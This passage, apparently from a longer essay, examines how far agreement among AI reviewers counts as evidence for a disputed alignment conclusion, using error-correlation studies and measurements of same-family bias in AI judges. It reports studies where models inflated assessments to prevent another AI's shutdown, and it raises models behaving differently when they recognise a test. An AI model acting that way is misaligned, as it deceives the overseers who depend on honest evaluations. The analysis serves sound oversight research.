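To raise the ceiling, the developer has to find endorsers who might not share the flaw. If a second group has its own flaw, also with an $s$ of 0.2, and the two groups are conditionally independent, the ceiling for both together is 25. Researchers have to measure whether models from different developers make different mistakes.

It also matters why the endorsers are likely to agree. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis, perhaps because they read the same test results, passed information to each other or had similar training. All of these can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they need different remedies. A's developer can stop X and Y from conferring by collecting their verdicts separately, and can give each fresh data. Neither step changes their training, which is identical for copies. According to Pilditch and colleagues,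 people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence, but seem to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately.

They also argue that standard Bayesian tools fail when sources talk to one another across a network. Goldman's equation still holds, but nobody has a good way to assign the probabilities it needs. If the endorsers discussed A's report freely before giving their verdicts, the board member could reasonably treat them as one endorser.

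### Should she assume independence until someone shows otherwise?

The philosopher John Pollock suggested a more generous rule to Goldman, that people may by default treat factors they know nothing about as irrelevant to a probability. If the board member knows of no connection between X and Y, she may then assume that they are conditionally independent and count both in full. Goldman replied that independence is a poor default because two people in the same field have very often learned from some third expert, even when neither has influenced the other.

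Pollock's rule does not support counting copies separately. It applies only when there is no contrary evidence, and the board member knows that copies have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. Models from two developers who have never worked together may still have learned from much of the same text, so Goldman's reply applies to them too, even though the rule might seem more useful there.

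### Followers who chose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle Goldman used to show it. Alves and Posselt set out Coady's argument in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. The probabilities in Goldman's calculation measure how confident a novice should be given her evidence. Goldman treats them as fixed, but learning that Y follows X may change the novice's opinion of X. Someone who can't forecast the weather may still be a good judge of forecasters, so if sensible people rely on a particular forecaster, that is a reason to think the forecaster is good.

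Coady is right about such cases, and Goldman's equation can accommodate them. Suppose the board member thinks X is equally likely to be a good reviewer, who endorses 90% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones, or a poor one, who endorses 70% and 50%. These average to the same 0.8 and 0.3 as before. Y never reads A's report but knows something about reviewers, and follows good ones 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time. If X endorses the conclusion and Y follows, the joint likelihood ratio is 0.51/0.12, or 4.25. X's endorsement alone gives 2.67, so Y's multiplies the ratio by about 1.6. Y adds evidence despite having looked like a non-discriminating reflector, because X's endorsement is more likely to have come from a good reviewer if the conclusion is true, and Y is more likely to follow a good reviewer.

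Barnett adds that Y's agreement counts as evidence here only because it reveals Y's good opinion of X. If the board member had known from the start that Y had vetted X and approved, X's endorsement alone would have had a ratio of 4.25, and Y's agreement would have added nothing.

A copy of X agrees with X because the same training produced both, not because it compared the available reviewers and chose X. Its agreement therefore lacks the vetting that made Coady's followers informative. If the developer asked the copy whether X is a good reviewer, the copy would apply X's own idea of good reviewing. Coady's argument does cover an AI system that studied the records of several unrelated reviewers and then picked X, provided that it would have noticed a bad record.

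### Followers who think for themselves

In a 2013 paper, Jennifer Lackey went further and argued that even a completely dependent opinion can add evidence if the follower is autonomous. An autonomous follower considers whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. Alves and Posselt's example is Abigail, a food analyst who endorses a colleague's finding that a pizza contained gluten without examining it herself. She knows the colleague's work, and the finding fits what she knows about food analysis. Lackey would count Abigail's opinion as additional support. A non-autonomous follower, who merely repeats what her source says, adds nothing, but Lackey says that such a person isn't forming beliefs rationally and so was never the expert's equal.

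Barnett agrees with Lackey about many of these cases but explains them differently. Suppose Chad checks the answer he has copied from Beth, and has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake. His agreement is then informative because he might have changed the answer. If Y likewise always went along with X's correct endorsements but with only half of the mistaken ones, Y's factor would be 1/0.5 = 2, and the joint ratio would rise from 2.67 to 5.3. If Chad's checking never leads him to change an answer, his agreement is no more evidence than blind copying.

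The chicken-sexers are a problem for Lackey's view because they can all be rational, autonomous and equally well informed, yet their agreement still counts as only one piece of evidence. Copies of a model are in much the same position. A second copy can read the first copy's report critically, look for contrary evidence and compare the conclusion with its background beliefs. But both copies have the same background beliefs and tend to look for the same kinds of contrary evidence. The second copy's careful checking helps only if it would catch mistakes that the first copy missed.

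According to Alves and Posselt, Lackey also holds that someone who asserts a claim outright takes responsibility for it and invites others to hold her to it. This may be a reason to give weight to a human reviewer who puts her name to A's conclusion, since she, unlike a copy of A, has a separate reputation to lose.

In the later *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague has said so. She hasn't seen the test results and couldn't answer his questions about them. Lackey considers this improper even if the oncologist knows that the diagnosis is true, because an expert should be able to respond to challenges. The board member could likewise question Y about B's objection. This would expose a system that had only passed on A's conclusion, but it would be much less useful for detecting a copy of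 A, which can probably give A's reasons as fluently as A can.

### What a copy could do that would count

Goldman described two ways Y can avoid adopting X's mistakes. Y can reach the belief without relying on X at all, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. An AI system can do either, even if it is a copy of the candidate, though the second is harder for a copy.

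A copy of A that runs a new experiment adds data that A didn't have, and the successor's behaviour in that experiment doesn't depend on what A believes. But the experiment has to address the disputed step. If the copy repeats A's honesty test with new questions, the board member learns more about the score, which B never disputed. B objected that the successor might recognise the test. An experiment that addresses this objection has to give different results depending on whether B is right. For example, it could compare the successor's honesty in an obvious test with its honesty in conversations it has no reason to think are tests.

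The copy still has to interpret the result. Suppose the experiment favours A's conclusion 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the copy shares A's optimism and reports half of all unfavourable results as favourable, a favourable report has a ratio of only 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5. The developer can prevent some of this loss by writing down before the experiment what would count against A. Someone without A's training can then compare the data with what the developer wrote.

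Rereading A's argument adds much less evidence. Another run may catch an arithmetic error or an overlooked line in a table, because those mistakes vary from run to run, but it will probably not catch an inference that the model always finds convincing. The copy has a better chance if it gets something A lacked, such as B's objection or an instruction to argue the opposite case. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, argues that groups which draw on a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis, and that autonomy among experts is valuable because it helps them do this. Giving ten copies ten different instructions might recover some of that variety, but it is unclear how much, since the same model would be judging every objection.

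The developer could measure how much evidence a copy's endorsement adds. It could give copies of A some reports with sound conclusions and others with mistakes A is known to have made before, show them A's endorsement of each report, and count how many of each kind they approve. If they approve 90% of the sound reports and 60% of the mistaken ones, the copy's factor is 1.5, the same as for the partly dependent endorser above.

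She also has to weigh A's supporters against B's. Goldman pointed out that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Suppose A's developer presents a hundred copies that all endorse A's conclusion, with an $s$ of 0.2, and two reviewers unconnected to A reject it. If those reviewers have X's rates and are conditionally independent of each other and of the copies, each rejection has a ratio of 0.2/0.7. The endorsements multiply the board member's odds by at most 5, however many copies there are, and the two rejections divide her odds by about 12. Her probability that A is right would fall from 20% to 9% or lower.

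## Measuring how far AI endorsers share their errors

How much evidence X's and Y's endorsements provide together depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes. Nobody yet knows the answer to questions like the one that divides A and B, so researchers can count mistakes only on questions with known answers. Several groups have done this for panels of language models.

Researchers give every model the same questions and record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The error correlation between two models is the ordinary correlation between their lists. Suppose models X and Y each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 4 of the same questions (20% of 20), and the correlation would be 0. If they missed exactly the same 20, it would be 1. If they share 12 mistakes, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5.

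For a larger panel, researchers average the correlations of all the pairs to get $r$. A formula from survey statistics, which they credit to Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, then gives the effective number of endorsers, meaning how many independent endorsers would carry about as much information as the $k$ actual ones:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The formula is based on how much the share of the panel that gets a question wrong varies from one question to the next. If the $k$ endorsers are equally accurate and err independently, the variance of this share is one endorser's variance divided by $k$, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Correlation between their errors multiplies the variance by $1 + (k-1)r$, so the panel has the same variance as a smaller independent one.

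Nine models with $r$ = 0.391 have an effective number of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. For an invented case of 100 near-copies with $r$ = 0.9, the effective number is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or 1.11. Adding more models with the same $r$ cannot raise the effective number above $1/r$. That limit is about 2.6 for the nine models and about 1.11 for the near-copies, which have practically reached it.

### Nine judges from seven families

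The 0.391 was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or a parent model. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

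| Dataset | $r$ | Effective number | Majority vote of the nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from simulating nine judges with the same individual error patterns who vote independently. The real panel fell short of the simulated panel by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points. Questions that are hard for everyone explain only part of this gap. When Kohli sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty, about two-thirds or more of the gap remained in every dataset.

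On MNLI, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were right. The odds that a unanimous answer was right were thus 10 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 for a typical model's answer on its own. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same accuracy as these models would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time when unanimous, which gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. The models' agreement was evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

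Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number for those seven was 1.93, lower than for all nine. A panel of 32 models did no better on the same three datasets, with effective numbers between 1.97 and 2.23 (Li, Yu and Li, 2026, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*).

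Kohli estimates that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. The comparison is rough because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each question from the pooled annotations, rather than tracking ten actual people across the questions. The human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

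### What changes with a different developer

A's developer could answer that it will find an endorser from a rival company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied what this might achieve by looking at how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. (These percentages can't go into the formula for the effective number, because they leave out questions that only one of the two models missed.)

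Kim and colleagues estimated how much each shared feature adds to this agreement. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated CVs against job descriptions, it added 0.021 to the correlation between the models' errors, an effect that was not statistically significant. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only dataset where they could check it.

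Accuracy mattered too, and on Helm it mattered much more than the developer. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on shared errors was about 13.5 points higher than that of two average models. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points. The strong systems the board member would most like to consult are also the ones whose remaining mistakes are most alike.

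Models from different companies can also resemble each other closely. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Other researchers have measured $r$ itself for models from the same family and from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 set-ups of AI judges that checked labels for online shopping data, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that handle both images and text. The last two columns of the table show the formula's result for a pair of endorsers, which would be 2 if they were independent.

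| Study | $r$, same family | $r$, different families | Effective number of a same-family pair | Effective number of a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (MNLI) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Hossain and colleagues (leading models) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.20 | 1.31 |

In three of the four studies, models from the same family shared more errors than models from rival developers did. The exception was the study by Hossain and colleagues, whose only same-family pairs were Gemini models. But the errors of models from rival developers were also strongly correlated in every study. A second endorser was worth 0.3 to 0.5 of an independent endorser if it came from another developer, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it came from the same family. The board member should therefore give Y somewhat more weight if it comes from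 a rival developer, but much less than a fully independent opinion. Most of the same-family pairs consisted of different models, so the errors of identical copies of A would probably be more strongly correlated than these figures suggest.

Adding weaker models to a panel may make it more independent than adding rival leading models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.41. A more independent panel can be less accurate because the extra members make more mistakes of their own.

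The highest correlation comes from forecasting, which is closer to the board member's problem because nobody knows the answer when the forecast is made. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean error correlation was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters. Spiro compares that correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work.

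There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.77. First, the models are old, and current ones might do better or worse. Second, Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and both models in a pair face the same outcome. If two forecasters who know nothing each gave 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions turned out yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts were uncorrelated. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table, and the human range is a fair comparison only if earlier researchers calculated it the same way.

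### Safety judgements and disputed alignment questions

All these tasks have answer keys, which disputed alignment questions lack. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how far AI systems' errors correlate on such questions, and no one can measure this until someone knows which answers are wrong. The closest measurements are of safety judgements.

Hossain and colleagues repeated their experiment with 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the dataset's preferred response 71% of the time on average. Their mean error correlation was 0.60, so the three were equivalent to 1.37 independent judges, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. When one of them was wrong, each of the others was wrong 72% of the time on average. Li and colleagues similarly found that 32 models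 judging whether online comments were toxic were equivalent to 1.68 independent judges.

But Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found high disagreement between AI models judging the safety of the same output, and found the models especially unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study used no reference answers, so its results don't show how often the judges were wrong together. Frequent disagreement does at least mean that a unanimous verdict isn't guaranteed.

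A faulty answer key can also make independent judges look correlated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 37 models chose the same wrong answers far more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. For six of those questions, the key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer.

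This problem is especially serious for accurate judges. Suppose two judges and the answer key are each wrong on 4% of two-option questions, all independently. Each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their measured error correlation would be 0.46, because nearly all their apparent shared errors would be on questions where both were right and the key was wrong. Errors in the key could explain part of the high correlation between leading models on RewardBench. They could matter even more for safety preferences, where people often disagree about the right label.

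Nobody knows whether the correlation on alignment questions would be higher or lower than in these studies. It could be higher because models from different developers were probably trained on much of the same alignment literature, and few experimental results could correct a mistaken view they all absorbed from it. It could also be lower because an assessment of a long report can go wrong in more ways than a choice between two responses. The board member has good reason to reject the assumption that X and Y are independent, but she can't assume that the correlation for A's report is the 0.4 or 0.6 found in these studies.

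### From an effective number to a likelihood ratio

Even if she knew $r$, she couldn't use the formula to calculate exactly how far to raise her odds. She could make a rough estimate by using the effective number as an exponent. X's endorsement had a likelihood ratio of 2.67 in the earlier example. If nine endorsers like X were worth 2.18 independent ones, their joint ratio would be 2.67 to the power of 2.18, or about 8.5. If all nine were independent, it would be about 6,800.

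The shortcut can work well with two endorsers. Suppose two judges have the average accuracy and correlation of the three leading models on the safety pairs, and are equally accurate whichever response is better. One judge's verdict has a ratio of 0.71/0.29, or 2.45. The second judge agrees with a correct verdict 89% of the time and with a mistaken one 72% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the ratio by only 1.23. The joint ratio is therefore about 3.0, compared with 3.1 from the shortcut.

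The shortcut can fail badly with larger groups. In the earlier example of a shared flaw, there was a 20% chance that every endorser would approve regardless of the truth, and ten approvals together had a ratio of only 1.2. If half the conclusions the endorsers review are true, their error correlation is 0.37 and their effective number is 2.3, so the shortcut would give a ratio of about 10 rather than 1.2.

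It fails because $r$ is an average over pairs and combines approvals of false conclusions with rejections of true ones. The ratio for unanimous approval depends on how often the whole group approves a false conclusion. Suppose each of three endorsers approves 30% of false conclusions, and any two of them both approve 15%. All three might never approve the same false conclusion, or the third might always approve when the other two do. The group would unanimously approve 0% of false conclusions in the first case and 15% in the second, although the correlations between pairs are identical. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a general proof that correlations between pairs can't show how often every judge is wrong at once.

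The effective number also depends on what researchers measure. On the same answers from 32 models, Li and colleagues got effective numbers of 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how closely the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied its errors were. So a developer who quotes an effective number should say which measure it is based on.

Counting unanimous mistakes directly would serve the board member better. An outside tester could give alignment reports with known flaws to each proposed endorser separately and record how often they all approve. If they all approve 20 of 100 flawed reports, her estimate of $s$ is 0.2, and unanimous approval can multiply her odds by at most about 5. With only 100 reports, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts the limit between about 3.5 and 7.5. The limit would be lower if the flaws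 in the test were easier to spot than those in A's own work.

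## Favouritism of AI reviewers towards related models

A test with flawed reports would show how often X and Y accept the same mistakes. But if unrelated models wrote all the reports, the test could miss any leniency X shows towards closely related models.

Same-family preference is the extra support a judge gives to a model of its own family, compared with what other judges give that same model. Suppose reviewer X belongs to A's model family and shares A's optimism about honesty tests. Because of that optimism, X would accept A's inference as readily if it came from B, which is the kind of shared mistake that error correlation measures. If X would have objected to the inference in B's report but accepts it in A's, X is favouring its own family. A reviewer from a rival developer could share A's mistakes without having this preference.

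Developers already use their own models to review alignment. In the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi reports Peter Wildeford's concern that Anthropic had Opus 4.6 itself and other Claude models do so much of its pre-release evaluation.

### Familiarity with a relative's text

An AI reviewer can favour related models without intending to and without knowing which model wrote a text. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a next word that it rates as probable. A model with similar training will rate many of the same words as probable, so it can predict the text easily. If AI judges also tend to score predictable text more highly, as earlier studies found, they will give higher scores to text by related models.

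In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 12 models that handle both images and text. Each model captioned 4,500 images and scored the captions from all 12. After adjusting for how high each model's scores tended to be and how good its captions were, they found that every model favoured its own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other models in the LLaVA family. Koyama and colleagues suspect that models in the same family favour one another because they share components and overlapping training data.

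### Separating preference from quality

A judge may prefer a related model's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can distort measurements of favouritism. The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), with one judge from each. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

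The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620. Each comparison divides one point between two families, so a judge's averages for the four families must add up to 2. The other three families therefore averaged (2 − 0.620)/3, or 0.460. The difference of 0.160 makes that judge look strongly biased.

But the other three judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544 on average. Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers removes the effect of quality and leaves a preference of 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. More than half of the apparent bias arose because the whole panel rated Qwen's answers highly.

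The mistake can also hide a preference. The Yi judge looked neutral because it gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. The other judges rated Yi's answers lowest, at 0.421, so the Yi judge favoured its family by as much as the Qwen judge did.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family preference (percentage points) |
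|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 |

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether human opinions of quality could explain the preference. Two researchers who didn't know who the authors were agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and adjusting for those verdicts barely changed the result.

Familiarity explained more of the preference. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each piece of a related model's text as to each piece of an unrelated model's. Awuni and colleagues estimated a regression coefficient for being in the same family, controlling for measured quality, style and length. The coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, when they added how predictable the judge found each answer. They warn that this doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the preference.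 Coefficients in this type of model can change for technical reasons when a variable is added, and a judge may find an answer predictable partly because it is good. A better test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

The size of the preference is also uncertain. In 55.4% of cases, reversing the order of the responses changed the winner. Those cases count as ties, so the estimate leaves out any preference in them. In the remaining cases the average preference was 21.1 points, against 6.7 overall, but these cases are not a random sample and may not be typical. Without the Qwen judge, the overall figure falls to 3.7. The models are several generations old, and the prompts were open-ended requests rather than technical reports.

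If a preference of about 7 points also applied to X's endorsements, it would weaken them as evidence less than the shared flaws discussed earlier. X endorsed 80% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. Adding 7 points to each lowers the likelihood ratio from 2.67 to 0.87/0.37, or 2.35, so X's endorsement would raise the board member's probability from 20% to 37% instead of 40%. X's rejection would become stronger evidence, dividing her odds by nearly 5 instead of 3.5. But if the preference increased only X's endorsements of false conclusions, to 60%, the ratio would be 1.33 and her probability would reach only 25%.

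### Evidence from newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent systems had large preferences for their own answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the names of the models that wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

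Scores and rankings could give opposite results on whether a judge favoured its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A developer who says that its reviewer marks related models strictly should therefore also show how that reviewer marks unrelated ones.

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places closer to first than judges from other families did. This figure combines each judge's ranking of its own answer with its ranking of the answer from the other model in its family, and the researchers say their analysis can't separate the two. If 1.27 is a plain average, self-preference alone would have produced only about 0.6, so models from the same family probably favoured each other too. The researchers would need more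 models per family and repeated answers from each model to settle this.

The study also can't distinguish favouritism from a difference of medical opinion, because the doctors' review of the answers is unfinished. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. Similarly, if A's sibling shared A's optimism about honesty tests, its extra support for A's report would look like same-family preference, even though it would support the same argument from anyone. The board member could ask someone to have an unrelated model reword A's argument. The sibling's extra support probably came from A's wording if it disappears after the change, and from a shared opinion if it remains.

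Other studies differ on how common the preference is. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges of the same writing, as Awuni and colleagues did. A Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its relative than the other judges were. *UXBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, reports that GPT-5.2 strongly favoured answers from GPT models, while Claude Opus 4.7 consistently marked Claude models down.

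The result closest to alignment research comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), in which AI agents explained parts of a model's internal computation. A GPT judge and a Gemini judge each gave their own family 5 or 6 points more for task accuracy than the other judge did. Neither showed a clear preference for its own family when scoring the quality of the descriptions. The Gemini judge gave almost every agent's descriptions higher scores than the GPT judge did, including GPT's, which it scored 10 points higher.

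Leniency towards all models can be a bigger problem than favouritism. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but one of the three rated every model about 1.2 points higher. The board member therefore needs figures for the reviewer that endorsed A, rather than a standard discount for every related reviewer.

### Protecting another AI system

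*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) asked AI models to assess another AI system in invented workplace scenarios where an honest assessment would lead to that system being shut down. Some models inflated the assessment without being told to, and the effect was usually stronger when records showed that the two systems had worked well together.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objections that these results may reflect how the researchers built the scenarios and that the models may have recognised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes only an outcome, not a motive. This answers people who thought the study had discovered loyalty between machines, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers would behave the same way in ordinary use.

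Dawn Song, who led the research, said that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the importance of achieving a goal. Some earlier experiments on self-preservation had used prompts with such language, and the behaviour almost vanished without it, as Kahn reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Song's team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use, but those runs tested a behaviour other than inflating assessments.

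An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, though not always of the same size. When it replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI system. The result is therefore weak evidence of favouritism towards related models, but it suggests that reviewers may go easier on a report when told that rejecting it would harm its author. The board member can ask the developer to leave the consequences for A out of the reviewers' instructions.

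### Hiding the author and crossing the reviewers

Hiding A's name is easy, but it probably won't remove much same-family preference. Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of their questions with the name of each answer's author showing, and the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges had already favoured their own answers when the names were hidden, as the familiarity explanation would predict.

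*Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This is good evidence that being told Claude is the author has little effect on those two models' scores. It doesn't show that they are neutral about Claude's writing, because the test changed only what they were told about the author.

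It works better to have each reviewer assess every candidate's report, because the board member can then compare a reviewer's score for a related model with the scores others give the same report. Suppose the reviewer related to A scores A's report 2 points above B's, and the reviewer related to B scores B's report 1 point above A's. If both favour their relatives equally, averaging cancels the bias and A's report is better by half a point.

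But the preferences may not be equal. If favouritism leads A's relative to add 2.5 points and B's relative to add 0.5, the same scores mean that B's report is better by half a point. Ansari and colleagues found a ninefold difference between their most and least partial judges, so unequal preferences are a realistic worry. She should add reviewers unrelated to either system and compare the result with and without the relatives. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge was related to a candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. In *Re-Search*, by contrast, GPT-5.4 came first whichever judge scored.

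Having a second model from the same family check an AI reviewer is less useful than having an unrelated model do it. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that an authority favoured a certain answer, and then had a second model audit the judge's verdict. An auditor from the judge's own family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the cues. Auditors from other families could do better, but the best one depended on the type of cue.

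Crossing can also produce disagreements unrelated to family. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic checked its Claude graders by having OpenAI's GPT-5 grade 250 of the same prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, a model from neither company. On inspection, the two graders turned out to measure even-handedness differently, and GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but didn't address the request. Crossing also can't remove mistakes that models from every family make.

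### Human reviewers and other developers

Human reviewers don't belong to a model family, but they are slow and often disagree. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three graduate-trained researchers for poor-quality work, and the other two agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs of short answers to everyday prompts. Reviewers of A's report would have to judge a disputed inference, and training may have pushed A's writing towards looking correct to people. If they used an assistant from A's family to summarise the report or draft their comments, some of the favouritism could return.

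Another developer can contribute tests as well as models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually blind to which model was being tested. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored as well as Anthropic's own models or better on alignment, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially at refusing to help with misuse.

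It is reassuring that a Claude judge rated o3, a rival's model, above the Claude models. But this doesn't show that the judge was neutral, for the same reason that Qwen's raw scores didn't show how biased the Qwen judge was. Anthropic published no scores from a non-Claude judge of the same conversations, so o3 might have beaten the Claude models by more under a different judge.

The set-up could also have disadvantaged OpenAI's models without any favouritism in the scoring. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. In one set of its own tests, OpenAI (2025) reused prompts that people had written to defeat particular models, and those prompts could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one test of resistance to manipulation,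 Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI had allowed for them. Neither company treats the results as an exact comparison.

The exercise took a lot of organising, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues expect such collaborations to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They think publishing the tests for anyone to run will often be more practical. A rival may also have commercial reasons to be harsh. OpenAI recommends independent evaluators, such as the US and UK government institutes, as a source of common testing tools.

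An independent organisation can also review the reasoning in a report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic published it with a review by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. A similar review of A's report could address the step that B disputes. The board member should ask which AI models the reviewers used, and whether any belong to A's family.

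## The developer's interest in the verdict

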